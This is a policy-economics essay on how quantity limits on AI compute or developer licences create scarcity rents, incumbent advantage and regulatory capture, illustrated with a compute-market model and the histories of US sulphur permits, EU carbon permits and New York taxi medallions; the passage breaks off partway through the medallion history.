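# Scarcity rents, incumbent advantage and regulatory capture under quantity limits on AI

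## How a limit on quantity creates valuable rights

A quantity limit fixes how much of something people may produce or use, or how many firms may produce it, and lets the price adjust. Import quotas, taxi licences and pollution caps are examples. In AI policy, the obvious thing to limit is compute, the processing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that companies use to train and run AI models. A government could also limit the number of frontier developers (companies that train models at or near the highest capability available) or the compute used for any single model.

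The usual argument for a quantity limit on AI is safety, but any binding limit also makes permission to proceed scarce and therefore valuable. Economists call this value a scarcity rent, where "rent" means income beyond what it takes to bring the product to market. The rent equals the gap between the price buyers pay under the limit and the cost of supply, multiplied by the quantity allowed. Who collects it depends on details of the rule that may have no bearing on safety. Anyone who expects to collect it has a reason to want the limit, possibly at a different level from the one safety requires.

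### A market for compute, with and without a cap

Take an invented market in which many data-centre operators sell compute by the chip-hour, meaning one chip running for one hour. Write Q for the billions of chip-hours sold in a year and P for the price in dollars. Demand is

P = 10 − 0.05Q,

so the most valuable uses are worth nearly $10 an hour, and each further billion hours goes to a use worth five cents less per hour than the one before. Supply costs $2 an hour at any volume. With no limit, competition pushes the price down to $2, and solving 2 = 10 − 0.05Q gives sales of 160 billion hours.

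Now the government caps the total at 120 billion and issues permits, each one a right to supply one chip-hour a year. Buyers bid for the smaller quantity until the price reaches 10 − 0.05 × 120 = $4. Supply still costs $2, so each hour sold earns $2 above cost, for a total of $240 billion a year. In the unlimited market, a rival would see the $4 price and take the business by offering $3, but under the cap the rival can't do this because it has no permit.

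Buyers lose more than the permit holders gain. The 40 billion hours that nobody now buys had uses worth between $2 and $4 each, on average $1 above cost, so buyers lose $40 billion of value that nobody else gains (a "deadweight loss"). Their total loss is $280 billion: $240 billion in higher payments plus the $40 billion of lost use. These figures exclude the harm that the cap prevents. If the expected harm from those 40 billion hours exceeded $40 billion a year, the cap would benefit society overall, but buyers would still pay permit holders the extra $240 billion.

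Fullerton (2008), in *Distributional Effects of Environmental and Energy Policy*, describes the same mechanism for power stations under a pollution quota, assuming that they can pollute less only by generating less. He points out that firms would normally like to restrict output and raise prices together. Antitrust law stops them, but a quota requires them to do it. If the compute suppliers in the example agreed to sell 120 billion hours instead of 160 billion, they would be running a cartel. Posner (1974), in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, infers that firms can hold prices above the competitive level more easily where an agency limits entry than where the law forbids collusion.

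How the burden is split depends on the shape of the supply and demand curves. Fullerton notes that when buyers can easily switch to a substitute, the price rises less and producers bear more of the loss. The compute example makes the simplifying assumption that supply cost is flat, which puts the whole burden on buyers. Real suppliers own land, power contracts and half-finished buildings that would lose value under a cap.

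A lasting permit is an asset as well as a permission. If it earns $2 every year, it is worth $20 to an investor who wants a 10 per cent return. Fullerton points out that, for land and company shares, the whole capital gain from a policy goes to whoever owns the asset when the policy is introduced, even if that owner sells soon afterwards. The same reasoning applies to permits. The first holder gets the gain, while a later holder pays $20 for an ordinary return and would lose the $20 if the government lifted the cap.

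### A tax with the same price and the same quantity

Suppose the government replaces the cap with a compute tax of $2 an hour. Suppliers need $4 to cover cost and tax, so the price is $4, buyers take 120 billion hours, and $40 billion of use is lost, as before. The only change is that the treasury collects the $240 billion.

This equivalence is general, under strong assumptions. *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), by the economist Martin Weitzman, showed that ordering a quantity and announcing a price are formally identical for a planner with complete knowledge and perfect certainty. Any advantage of one over the other therefore comes from what the planner doesn't know.

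That exception is large for AI. In *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited*, a paper on climate policy, Pizer (1997) explains that a tax fixes the marginal cost of complying but leaves the amount of compliance uncertain, while a quota or permit scheme fixes the amount and leaves the cost uncertain. Suppose demand for compute grows to P = 12 − 0.05Q. Under the cap, use stays at the government's target of 120 billion hours, the price rises to $6, and the rent doubles to $480 billion, making each permit twice as valuable. Under the $2 tax, the price stays at $4, the treasury collects $320 billion, and use climbs back to 160 billion hours, above the target.

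Cheaper hardware also raises the rent. If the cost of supply falls from $2 to $1 under the original demand, the capped price stays at $4 and the rent rises to $360 billion, because none of the saving reaches buyers. So in a growing industry with falling costs, a fixed cap becomes more valuable to permit holders every year without any effort on their part. The economist Anne Krueger, in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974), likewise expected import licences in developing countries to gain value if imports were held constant while national income grew.

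There are still good reasons to fix a quantity. Weitzman's example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. A planner who announced a price for flights would not know how many aircraft would turn up, and too few would mean disaster. If the danger from AI rises steeply past some level of compute, a government has a similar reason to prefer a cap. Weitzman adds in a footnote that where an executive agency sets prices and a legislature sets quantities, the price method is more flexible but may be more likely to give way to special interests.

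### The cap that permit holders would choose

The rent at any cap Q is the margin times the volume:

R(Q) = (P − 2) × Q = 8Q − 0.05Q².

The total scarcity rent is zero when the cap is too loose to bind or allows nothing. Between these extremes, the rent rises and then falls as the cap tightens.

| Cap (billion chip-hours) | Price | Rent ($ billion) | Value of lost use ($ billion) | Buyers' total loss ($ billion) |
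|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 (not binding) | $2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 120 | $4 | 240 | 40 | 280 |
| 80 | $6 | 320 | 160 | 480 |
| 40 | $8 | 240 | 360 | 600 |

The rent R peaks at $320 billion under a cap of 80 billion hours, where its slope, 8 − 0.1Q, reaches zero. A monopolist would choose the same output because it faces the same demand and cost, and so solves the same equation.

Consider a firm that receives free permits in proportion to the cap, say a quarter of whatever total the government sets. It earns $60 billion at a cap of 120, $80 billion at 80 and $60 billion again at 40. A firm with a tenth of the permits, or a half, would also do best at 80. The danger of compute appears nowhere in the calculation. If the safest level is 120, the firm's interest is in a tighter limit than safety requires. If the safest level is 40, the same firm has a reason to argue for a looser one. (A treasury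 that taxed compute or auctioned the permits and cared only about revenue would aim at 80 too.)

This calculation fits a firm that sells compute. An AI company that uses all its own compute loses useful work when the cap tightens. If its share of the market's use equals its share of the permits, and it keeps the benefit of that use, its total gain is largest at 160, where the cap does not bind. If its share of use is half its share of permits, its preferred cap is about 107. A developer that can pass the higher price of compute on to its customers is in the same position as a seller, so a cap of 80 looks attractive again.

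Customers pay for the value of a permit even when the supplier received it free. The supplier charges $4 an hour instead of $2 because it could always sell the permit for the difference. Economists call the profit a firm makes this way a windfall profit. European power companies are the best-known example.

In 1975 the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock set out to explain why governments so often use direct controls when most economists prefer taxes. According to Gary Yohe, who wrote a comment on their argument, their answer was that the people to be regulated prefer quantity controls and have the means to press that preference on politicians. The tendency has exceptions. *Pollution Regulation of Competitive Markets* models a handful of large firms with partly differentiated products, and proves that either a well-chosen tax or a well-chosen cap with trading can leave firms with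 higher profits than no regulation. In the compute market above, where many suppliers compete at a flat cost, a tax gives them no extra profit.

### Four kinds of limit on AI

Not every restriction creates a rent. In *Environmental Taxes and the Double-Dividend Hypothesis*, Fullerton and Metcalf (1997) distinguish direct regulations that create scarcity rents from those that don't. The distinction is useful for AI because people use the word "limit" for rules that work in quite different ways.

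A cap on total compute, the case worked out above, creates a scarce right that has a price. If holders are allowed to trade permits, the arrangement is cap-and-trade, and a newcomer can enter by buying permits at the market rate. Without trading, a newcomer that has no allocation can't enter, however good its technology is.

A fixed number of licences also creates a scarce right. A licence permits a named firm to operate or release a product, but need not restrict how much the firm sells, so its value depends on how hard the licensees compete. Suppose the government licenses three compute suppliers and each chooses its output taking the other two's as given, as in the standard textbook model of a few large sellers. Each sells 40 billion hours, the price is $4 and the three share $240 billion in rent, the same outcome as under a cap of 120 billion hours. A single licensee would sell 80 billion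 hours and earn the full $320 billion. With seven licensees, total sales rise to 140 billion hours and the rent falls to $140 billion. If even two licensees sell an identical product and undercut each other without restraint, the price falls to $2 and the licences are worth nothing. The number of licences alone is therefore not enough to determine the rent, although a small number is a warning that the rent may be large.

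A ceiling on the size of each training run creates no permits to hoard or sell, because any firm may train up to the ceiling and none may exceed it. It affects the leading firms first. They have to stop growing their models while followers continue until they reach the same size, so a ceiling tends to erode a lead. Leaders may still have better methods and data, however, and these count for more once everyone has the same compute. A lead is also more likely to last if the government sets the ceiling below the size of an existing model and lets the owner go on selling it. That model then becomes a scarce asset, because no rival may lawfully match it by training one as large.

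Approval open to any firm that passes a test creates no scarce right either, but it does raise the cost of entry. If testing, documentation and security cost $500 million a year whatever a firm's size, that adds a little over a cent an hour for a supplier of 40 billion chip-hours and 50 cents for a supplier of one billion, on top of a $2 cost. The large firm could raise its price towards $2.50 before the small firm could profitably undercut it. This is an incumbent advantage, meaning any benefit existing firms have over new ones, whether it comes from permits, fixed compliance costs or closed entry. The $500 million is a cost and not a rent, because it is spent on tests and engineers. But if the examiners can handle only five applications a year, a place in the queue is a scarce right, whatever the statute calls it. Bills to license frontier developers can combine open approval with a limit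 on numbers, so their detailed provisions on numbers and deadlines are important.

### Who receives the right

Where a limit does create a scarce right, someone has to decide who gets it. There are four common ways.

Grandfathering means giving permits free to existing firms according to their past activity, so the rent goes to the incumbents and their shareholders. Firms cannot increase their share if the formula uses a year that ended before anyone expected the scheme, but if it tracks current capacity, they can get more permits by building. Krueger describes import licences in India, which officials allotted in proportion to the size of each firm's plant. A manufacturer could gain by enlarging a factory that was already partly idle for lack of imported materials, because a bigger factory brought more licences. The AI equivalent would be a company installing chips it cannot run so that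 it qualifies for permits.

Under a lottery the rent goes to the winners. If they may resell, the compute still ends up with the firms that value it most, and the winners keep the money. But if tickets are cheap, the lottery would attract many shell companies. Krueger describes a similar problem in a system that divides import licences for consumer goods among all the importers who apply. Each applicant receives less than it would like but enough to survive, so too many small firms enter the trade and together handle a volume that fewer firms could handle at lower cost.

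Under official discretion, a minister or agency chooses which firms get the rights. Those firms receive the rent, minus what they spent to be chosen. The methods Krueger lists include traveling to the capital, locating the head office there, hiring officials' relatives, hiring the officials themselves when they retire, and bribery. Bribes pass part of the rent to the officials.

An auction sells the permits to the highest bidders. In the compute market, competing bidders will offer up to $2 for each chip-hour, so the treasury receives close to the full $240 billion. Fullerton therefore groups the auction with the tax, which also captures the rent for the government, and groups free permits with the plain quota, which also leaves the rent with firms. Capturing the rent this way depends on having enough bidders and on none of them having a foreclosure value, which is the extra amount a dominant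 firm will pay, above what a permit is worth in its own use, to keep it from a rival.

Who keeps the scarcity rents affects efficiency as well as fairness. *Environmental Controls, Scarcity Rents, and Pre-Existing Distortions* (Fullerton and Metcalf, 1997) starts with an economy where taxes on wages already discourage work. Rents left in private hands raise prices, which reduces what wages can buy and discourages work further. The paper lists both ordinary quantity restrictions and some tradable permit schemes among the policies with this effect, so making permits tradable doesn't solve the problem.

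### Spending money to win the rent

So far the $240 billion has been a transfer from buyers to somebody else, and society as a whole is $40 billion poorer. Until the late 1960s most economists treated monopolies and tariffs in this way, and the losses they measured were embarrassingly small. *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept* (Tullock 2003) reproduces two estimates of the annual loss from monopoly in the United States, 0.07 and 0.01 per cent of national product. Tullock's original 1967 article, *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (reprinted 2008), opened with the puzzle of why practices that economists normally deplore seemed to cost so little.

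Tullock's answer was that people spend resources to capture the transfer. A firm that could earn $100 of monopoly profit by spending $99 to force out its rivals will spend the $99. Its accounts will then show a profit of only $1, so an investigator will conclude that the monopoly hardly matters, even though $99 of effort produced nothing. Similarly, theft only moves goods from one owner to another, but the thief's time and the victim's locks use up resources. Tullock cared most about firms that invest in getting protection from government. Krueger, who did not cite Tullock's article, named the practice "rent-seeking" in 1974. It means spending money and effort to obtain a rent rather than to produce something.

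In Krueger's model, people work in farming or in distributing imports. A quota on imports raises distributors' earnings above the farm wage, so people leave farming to seek import licences. They keep leaving until the average earnings of everyone in distribution, successful or not, have fallen to the farm wage. Food output falls, but imports don't rise because the quota fixes them. The total rent equals the farm wage multiplied by the number of people occupied in seeking it. Krueger concludes that a quota with competition for licences costs society as much as the equivalent tariff plus the value of the rents. Applied to the compute cap at 120, this raises the social cost from $40 billion to as much as $280 billion, the buyers' entire loss.

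Krueger also estimated the size of these rents. For India in 1964, she put rents of all kinds at 14.6 billion rupees, or 7.3 per cent of national income, most of it from import licences. For Turkey in 1968, she put rents from import licences alone at about 15 per cent of national product. She called both figures rough. The Turkish one assumes that a 50 per cent markup would have covered wholesalers' ordinary costs. Both figures measure the value of the rents, which equals the resources wasted in pursuing them only if competition for the licences was as fierce as in the model.

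Posner gives two conditions under which competition uses up the whole rent. First, seeking the right must be competitive, so that firms keep spending until the last dollar adds only a dollar to the expected value of the prize and nobody expects a profit from taking part. Second, the cost of seeking must be constant, so that no contestant can do it more cheaply and keep the difference. When both conditions hold, a dollar is spent to capture a dollar, as Higgins, Shughart and Tollison put it in *Free entry and efficient rent seeking*.

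The outcome changes when there are few contestants. Suppose firms compete for the whole $240 billion, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total lobbying spending. If there are n identical firms, each does best by spending $240 billion × (n − 1)/n², which brings the total to $240 billion × (n − 1)/n. Two firms would spend $120 billion in total, four would spend $180 billion and ten would spend $216 billion. Four firms would therefore waste three-quarters of the rent and keep an expected $15 billion each. Other contest rules produce different totals, and Tullock and others found that spending by a fixed number of bidders could even exceed the prize. Higgins and colleagues object that the number of bidders is never simply given. If somebody sets it, firms will lobby over that decision too.

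Frontier AI has only a handful of plausible contestants, so by this arithmetic a good part of the rent would probably remain as profit. The arithmetic also leads to a trade-off that Krueger recognised. A government can prevent the waste by closing the contest, but it then openly favours one group. Leaving the contest open makes the favouritism less visible but increases the waste. Krueger concludes that giving one importer a monopoly will generally leave a country with a higher real income than letting many compete for licences. An auction can avoid this trade-off, because the treasury can spend the winning bid, whereas the time spent on lobbying is lost.

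Firms can compete over the level of the limit as well as their share of it. Rent-seeking can then become regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators are steered towards the regulated industry's interest and away from the public's. A firm that spends heavily to win permits under a sensible cap is seeking a rent, but the cap may remain sensible. An example of capture would be a cap of 80 where the evidence on danger supported 120. Lobbying records alone can't show whether a cap of 80 results from capture, because the evidence might really support 80, and the permit holders would collect the same $320 billion either way.

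## Emission permits given away free in the United States and Europe

In 1990 the United States Congress capped power stations' emissions of sulphur dioxide, the main cause of acid rain, and gave the stations' owners nearly all of the tradable permits free. The law's drafters expected the permits to be worth about $5 billion a year once the programme was fully running. In 2005 the European Union started a similar scheme for carbon dioxide, in which governments handed out more than 2.2 billion one-tonne permits a year, almost all of them free.

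Both schemes are examples of grandfathering, and both left good records, which economists have used to work out who got the rent and how much of it polluters needed as compensation. It is harder to establish whether a cap could have passed without free permits.

### How Congress divided the sulphur permits

Joskow and Schmalensee (1998), in *The Political Economy of Market-Based Environmental Policy*, reconstructed the American allocation of permits from government files on 3,842 existing and planned generating units. Schmalensee had helped prepare the Bush administration's proposals, and Joskow had sat on the committee that advised the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on the rules.

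From 1995 to 1999 the cap covered only the 261 dirtiest units. The basic formula multiplied a unit's average annual fuel use in 1985–87, measured in British thermal units (Btu) of heat, by 2.5 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million Btu. A unit that had burned 40 trillion Btu of coal a year would get 50,000 permits a year, each good for one ton. From 2000 the cap covered almost every fossil-fuelled power station, and the core formula used 1.2 pounds or the unit's 1985 emission rate, whichever was lower. At 1.2 pounds, the same unit would get 24,000 permits a year. Because the base years were already over, nobody could earn more permits by burning more coal.

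Congress added about 30 further provisions to the later formula, some of which applied to very few beneficiaries. One covered a utility supplying electricity, steam and natural gas to a city and one adjoining county, or a state authority serving the same area. These were Consolidated Edison and the Power Authority of the State of New York. Another helped small, old units on systems with fewer than 78,000 customers, and two units in Springfield, Missouri, qualified. Senator Quentin Burdick of North Dakota, who chaired the Senate's environment committee, obtained extra permits for stations in his state that burned lignite, a low-grade coal.

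A clause called the ratchet then cut almost all of these claims to fit a fixed total, by about 9.6 per cent when most of the people involved had expected less than 5. Because the total was fixed, extra permits for one utility left fewer for the others. Most of the rent-seeking was therefore over shares of the cap and did little to loosen it. The main exception was a late bonus of 200,000 permits a year in 1995–99 for Illinois, Indiana and Ohio, worth about $40 million a year at the expected price of $200 each.

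Independent power producers and fast-growing utilities worried that established utilities would hoard their permits and refuse to sell at any price. The EPA therefore held back 2.8 per cent of each unit's permits and sold them at an annual auction, beginning in 1993. It returned the proceeds to the units in proportion to the permits it had withheld from each. New entrants could always buy some permits, but they had to pay for what established utilities had received free, and their money went to those utilities instead of the treasury.

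### Who won the allocation fight

Once an acid rain law became likely, the dirtiest states did badly in the division of permits for 2000–2009, even though they had the most to lose and their representatives held powerful posts. John Dingell of Michigan, in the House, and Robert Byrd of West Virginia, in the Senate, had blocked acid rain bills for most of the 1980s.

Units with emission rates above the 1.2-pound standard had been emitting 13 million tons a year. They would have received 5.4 million permits under the core formula, scaled to the same total, but received 4.7 million under the final law. The cleanest units had been emitting about 363,000 tons and received 864,000 permits, more than twice what they needed. Joskow and Schmalensee also compared each state's allocation with the average of three plausible alternatives. California received three times this benchmark, while West Virginia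 received 18 per cent less and Pennsylvania 14 per cent less.

Their explanation is that clean states outnumbered dirty ones. Congress never held a recorded vote on the allocation, so they simulated votes by assuming that members would back whichever rule gave their state more permits. In these simulations, cutting every state's emissions by the same percentage loses to the core formula by 70 to 24 in the Senate. If members object to even the smallest loss, the final allocation beats the core formula by 50 to 44 in the Senate but loses by 209 to 220 in the House. If they ignore changes below 5 per cent, it wins easily in both chambers.

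The coal states may also have wanted to protect mining jobs. Several of them produced high-sulphur coal, and their senators fought to keep miners employed. The senators secured 3.5 million bonus permits over five years for utilities that installed scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the exhaust and so let a power station keep burning that coal. Byrd's plan for generous aid to displaced miners failed by one vote.

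A state's seats on the relevant committees predicted very little about its share of the permits. States did better if they were large swing states in the presidential election, had a close and important race for governor, or supplied leaders of the House energy committee. Joskow and Schmalensee could not tell which of these measures of influence mattered, because they had only 48 observations and the measures were closely correlated. Their results are more consistent with a broad majority serving its own interests, and granting some favours, than with capture by a few insiders.

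Schmalensee and Stavins (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, judge that the market performed well, though they attribute part of its low cost to the earlier deregulation of railways. The permits were a less secure asset than they looked. The 1990 law let Congress cancel them without compensation, and by 2012 court rulings and newer pollution rules had pushed their price close to zero.

### Why a power company charges for a permit it got free

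In 1990 most American utilities sold electricity at prices that state regulators set to cover costs. A free permit added nothing to those costs, so much of its value went to customers. The law's drafters seem to have understood this. When they gave bonus permits to plants in Illinois, Indiana and Ohio, they excluded three that sold mainly to federal uranium works at cost plus a margin, presumably because the permits' value would have gone back to the government.

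Europe's power companies, by contrast, mostly sold into wholesale markets where they set their own offers. Suppose a gas-fired station spends €40 on fuel to generate one megawatt-hour (MWh) and emits 0.48 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Its owner has free permits, which sell for €20 each. If the market price is €45, running the station brings in €5 more than the fuel costs. But it also uses up 0.48 of a permit, which the owner could have sold for €9.60. The owner would do better to switch the station off for that hour and sell the permits. Running it becomes worthwhile only when the price reaches €49.60, and the same is true for an owner who paid for the permits.

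In a competitive wholesale market, the most expensive station needed to meet demand sets the price that all stations receive. With permits at €20 per tonne, that price rises by €9.60 per MWh if the station burns gas and emits 0.48 tonnes per MWh, and by €17 if it burns coal and emits 0.85 tonnes. The permit price and emission rates come from *CO2 cost pass-through and windfall profits in the power sector* (Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen, 2006). The table applies them to three kinds of station, assuming each runs as much as before.

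| Change in profit per MWh | Coal sets the price, permits bought | Coal sets the price, permits free | Gas sets the price, permits bought | Gas sets the price, permits free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear (needs no permits) | +€17.00 | +€17.00 | +€9.60 | +€9.60 |
| Gas | +€7.40 | +€17.00 | €0 | +€9.60 |
| Coal | €0 | +€17.00 | −€7.40 | +€9.60 |

A company with enough free permits to cover its emissions gains the whole rise in the electricity price, whatever fuel it burns. A nuclear operator gains just as much without any permits, so auctioning them would not reduce its windfall. The only loser in the table is a coal station that has to buy its permits when gas sets the price.

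The price of electricity can rise by less than the permit cost. Sijm and colleagues distinguish between what generators add to their offers and how much the market price rises. Customers may use less power, so that a cheaper station sets the price. Permit costs can also change the order in which stations run, with gas displacing coal, and the price then rises by less than the permit cost of the station now at the margin. Generators may also add less than the full permit cost to their offers because they fear government intervention if profits look excessive. And if they expect future free permits to depend on today's output or emissions, they have a reason to keep producing and charge less than the full permit price.

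### What the measurements found

Sijm and colleagues estimated the pass-through rate, the share of permit costs that reaches the electricity price, from contracts traded in 2005 for delivery in 2006. They subtracted fuel costs from the power price and measured how closely the remainder followed the cost of carbon permits. The rate was 78 per cent at peak and 80 per cent off-peak in the Netherlands, and 117 per cent at peak and 60 per cent off-peak in Germany.

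A rate above 100 per cent suggests that something else was pushing prices up. The method assumes that only fuel and carbon costs changed, but gas prices rose sharply that year, and gas-fired power stations set the German price in some peak hours. So they also compared each hour's price on the German exchange with the price in the same hour of 2004, before the scheme began. This also pointed to full pass-through, although companies passed on less in January and in September, when Germans were publicly debating whether companies should charge for free permits at all. Neither test fully isolates the effect of carbon costs, and their summary range of 60 to 100 per cent seems about as precise as the data allow.

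In a model of the power markets in Belgium, France, Germany and the Netherlands, a €20 permit price raises power companies' annual profits from €13.9 billion to €27.5 billion if the companies are competitive and customers don't respond to price. About €5.9 billion of the increase comes from higher power prices and would arise even if companies bought every permit. The other €7.7 billion is the value of the free permits. If customers respond strongly to price, the total gain falls to €8 billion. If large companies are already using their market power to keep prices high, the gain is about €5 billion to €6 billion, all of it from the free permits. In that case, profits would fall slightly if companies had to buy every permit.

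The model leaves out new investment, so it describes the first years of a scheme better than the long run. Actual profits in 2005 may also have been lower than the modelled ones. Frontier Economics, a consultancy, estimated the windfall of the four largest Dutch producers that year at only €19 million, assuming they had sold 90 per cent of their output in earlier years when carbon was cheap. Sijm and colleagues estimate a windfall of €300–600 million for the Dutch power sector in a typical year.

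Spain provides better evidence, because researchers could see the inputs to individual companies' decisions. In *Pass-Through of Emissions Costs in Electricity Markets*, Fabra and Reguant (2014) used detailed market data to estimate how companies bid and how the price responded, and found that companies passed on almost all of their emissions costs. Companies had little reason to absorb part of the cost, because demand for electricity hardly changes with price from one hour to the next and they sell through frequent auctions. In a summary of the research, the Madrid university UC3M puts the resulting windfall at 80 per cent of emissions costs.

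That result dates from 2004–2006 and depends on which power stations set the price. In 2026, according to Ember's *Renewables shield Spanish consumers from elevated gas prices*, gas has influenced Spanish power prices in only 9 per cent of hours, mainly because wind and solar generation has grown. A rise in the carbon price would probably add much less to Spanish bills now than it did then.

### Auctions for power, free permits for heavy industry

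From 2013 the EU stopped giving free permits to most power generators and made them buy permits at auction. Some lower-income member states could temporarily keep giving out free permits to help modernise their power sectors. Consumers had already been paying for the permits through their bills, so auctioning mainly moved the money from shareholders to governments.

Steel, cement and chemical producers kept most of their free permits. They compete with factories outside Europe that pay no carbon price, so they may be unable to raise prices without losing sales. Production could then move abroad, along with its emissions, which is known as carbon leakage. The EU gave exposed industries free permits according to a benchmark based on the cleanest tenth of installations making the same product, so dirtier plants had to buy some of the permits they needed. But the test for exposure was generous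 because, under the rules that began in 2013, a sector could qualify through heavy foreign trade alone, even if carbon was a small part of its costs.

Martin, Muûls, de Preux and Wagner (2014), in *Industry Compensation under Relocation Risk*, checked this policy by interviewing managers at several hundred manufacturing firms in six European countries. They asked how likely future carbon pricing was to make the firm cut production or move it abroad, and how free permits would change that. They concluded that the EU was substantially overcompensating industry for the risk of relocation, because many permits went to firms that would have stayed anyway. Giving the same number of permits to the firms whose decisions they would change could have cut the risk of job losses by more than half.

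The answers are only statements of intent, and managers had some reason to exaggerate the threat. But if all of them exaggerated, the true overpayment would be larger, because even fewer firms would have needed the help.

The EU has started to replace these free permits with a charge on imports. Under a law adopted in 2023, importers of cement, steel, aluminium, fertiliser and some other goods face a carbon charge from 2026, and European producers of those goods get fewer free permits as the charge grows. Their free allocation falls by 2.5 per cent in 2026 and by nearly half by 2030, and ends in 2034. The phase-out for heavy industry has barely started more than twenty years after the scheme began, and it leaves out industries that the import charge doesn't cover.

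### How many free permits would have been enough

A government can fully compensate industries for an emissions cap by giving away only a small share of the permits. Goulder, Hafstead and Dworsky (2010), in *Impacts of Alternative Emissions Allowance Allocation Methods under a Federal Cap-and-Trade Program*, modelled a nationwide US carbon cap. Giving away less than 15 per cent of the permits generally prevented profit losses in the most vulnerable industries. Giving away all of them heavily overcompensated those industries, in many cases more than doubling their profits. When the government instead auctioned the permits and used the money to cut income tax rates, the loss of national output was about a third smaller.

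A small share can be enough because customers carry most of the cost. Suppose a firm needs E permits at a price of t each and recovers a fraction r of that bill through higher prices. It also has costs A, from cutting emissions and losing sales, that it can't recover. If it has to buy every permit, it loses (1 − r)tE + A. Free permits covering a fraction s of its needs are worth stE, so it breaks even when

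s = (1 − r) + A/(tE).

If the firm recovers 90 per cent of its permit bill and A equals 5 per cent of that bill, it needs 15 per cent of its permits free. A steelmaker facing world prices might recover only 20 per cent and, with the same A, would need 85 per cent free. A power company with many nuclear stations may need no free permits, because it also earns the higher price on its carbon-free power and can recover more than its whole permit bill.

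The British power sector falls in between. Sijm and colleagues report that consultants to the UK government estimated the sector would gain £800 million a year from the scheme at a carbon price of €15. The sector emitted 157 million tonnes a year and received free permits for 134 million. In the consultants' model, free permits for 45 million tonnes, or 29 per cent of its emissions, would have been enough for the sector as a whole to break even. Some companies would still have lost money while others gained, so a government that wanted to protect every company would have to give away more permits or target them better.

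### When the first allocation changes the outcome

None of this necessarily affects who ends up using the permits. Companies that can cut emissions cheaply will sell permits to companies that can't, whoever held the permits at the start. Hahn and Stavins (2011), in *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance*, call this the independence property. When it holds, the initial allocation changes neither the total cost of meeting the cap nor the final use of permits. A legislature can then give permits to the interests whose support it needs without making the policy more expensive, ignoring what the government could have done with auction revenue.

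It also means that free permits do not, by themselves, give an incumbent lower running costs than an entrant, because both treat each permit they use as costing the market price. The free permits do make the incumbent richer, which could still be an advantage if the entrant has trouble borrowing.

Hahn and Stavins list several things that can break the property, including costly trading, uncertainty about prices, and rules that make future permits depend on what a firm does now. They found that it held reasonably well in most of the American and European schemes they reviewed. Rules on plant closures show how it can fail. Many European governments took free permits away from plants that shut, in effect paying old plants to stay open. American law had done the opposite in at least one case, giving permits to two Wisconsin units that had closed in 1988. Those permits were a pure gift, but they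 couldn't distort the decision to run the units because they didn't depend on it.

Market power is a more serious problem. Hahn (1984), in *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights*, analysed a permit market with one firm large enough to influence the price. Suppose there are 100 one-tonne permits, and that a dominant firm and a group of small firms would each emit 100 tonnes without a cap. For each side, the first tonne of cuts costs $1, the second $2, and so on. The cheapest way to meet the cap is for each side to hold 50 permits. The permit price is then $50, and the cuts cost about $2,500 in total.

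If the dominant firm starts with F free permits, it makes the most money by ending up with (100 + F)/3 permits. With 80 free permits it should sell 30, but it sells only 20 to push the price up to $60. With 20 it should buy 30, but it buys only 20 to hold the price down to $40. Either way, the total cost of meeting the cap rises to about $2,600. The firm has a reason to manipulate the price unless it starts with exactly 50 permits, in which case it doesn't need to trade.

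The added cost here is modest, and Europe's carbon market has thousands of participants. A market with a handful of large buyers would be closer to Hahn's case. The dominant firm in that case cares only about its own costs of meeting the cap. If the firms that need its permits were its competitors, withholding permits would also have foreclosure value, and the firm might refuse to sell at prices it would otherwise accept.

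### Did free permits buy the votes?

The usual defence of free permits is that without them there would have been no cap. Sijm and colleagues say that a main purpose of free allocation in both the American and the European schemes was to win the support of large emitters. On this view a windfall of several billion euros a year may be a reasonable price for a limit on emissions that lasts for decades.

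The American record supports a weaker version of the argument. Joskow and Schmalensee describe two general bonuses as attempts to "buy off" organised groups of states: 50,000 permits a year for ten dirty Midwestern states and 125,000 for the clean ones. Together these came to about 2 per cent of the annual total. The states that had fought hardest against the law received fewer permits than simple formulas would have given them, and the law still passed. But every utility got most of its permits free, and nobody knows how Congress would have voted on a law that made utilities pay $5 billion a year.

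Free permits haven't always been enough to get a cap passed. In 2009 the House of Representatives narrowly passed the Waxman–Markey bill, a national carbon cap that would have given away most of its permits in the early years, but the Senate never voted on it. In Europe the voting rules may have mattered as much as the free permits. The European Commission had proposed a carbon tax in 1992, but it failed because tax measures needed the agreement of every member state. The trading scheme needed only a qualified majority.

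The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative is a more direct test because it made polluters pay from the beginning. It caps carbon dioxide from power stations in a group of north-eastern American states. Ten states launched it in 2009 and chose to auction about 90 per cent of the permits. Most of the generators sold into competitive wholesale markets and would have charged customers for the permits even if they had received them free, and by then Europe's windfalls were public knowledge. The states spent much of the auction revenue on energy efficiency and help with bills, which gave other groups a reason to support the scheme.

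Companies paid little at first because cheap natural gas and a recession kept emissions well below the cap. Permits soon sold for about $2, close to the minimum price. An industry will more readily accept a price of $2 than one of €20. But the member states kept auctioning permits even after they cut the cap by 45 per cent in 2014.

The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative has had trouble keeping its members. New Jersey left at the end of 2011 and came back in 2020, and Virginia joined in 2021 and left at the end of 2023. If the states had given permits away, companies holding years of free permits might have lobbied to stay, since leaving would have made those permits worthless. It is unclear whether the lobbying would have worked, and the states would have lost most of their auction revenue.

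## New York taxi medallions

In most of Manhattan, only a taxi with a medallion, a metal plate fixed to its bonnet, may pick up passengers who hail it in the street. New York City fixed the number of these licences in 1937. A medallion's price eventually passed $1 million, then fell by more than 80 per cent in about five years. A medallion has no end date, unlike a pollution permit, which a power station uses up when it emits a tonne. A medallion's price therefore includes the scarcity rent that buyers expect in every future year, and people who bought near the peak paid for rent they never received.

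### From $10 to $1 million

During the Depression, so many unemployed workers took up taxi driving that cabs filled the streets and fare wars broke out. Bagchi recounts in *A Tale of Two Cities* that the city's aldermen responded by freezing the number of licences at 13,595. The licences originally cost $10, according to Wyman's *Taxi Regulation in the Age of Uber* (2017). Some owners thought the $10 annual renewal fee was too high and let their licences lapse, so the total fell to 11,787 in the 1940s and stayed there for about fifty years. From 1996 the city auctioned about 1,800 more, with the state legislature approving each batch, and by 2015 there were 13,587, eight fewer than in 1937.

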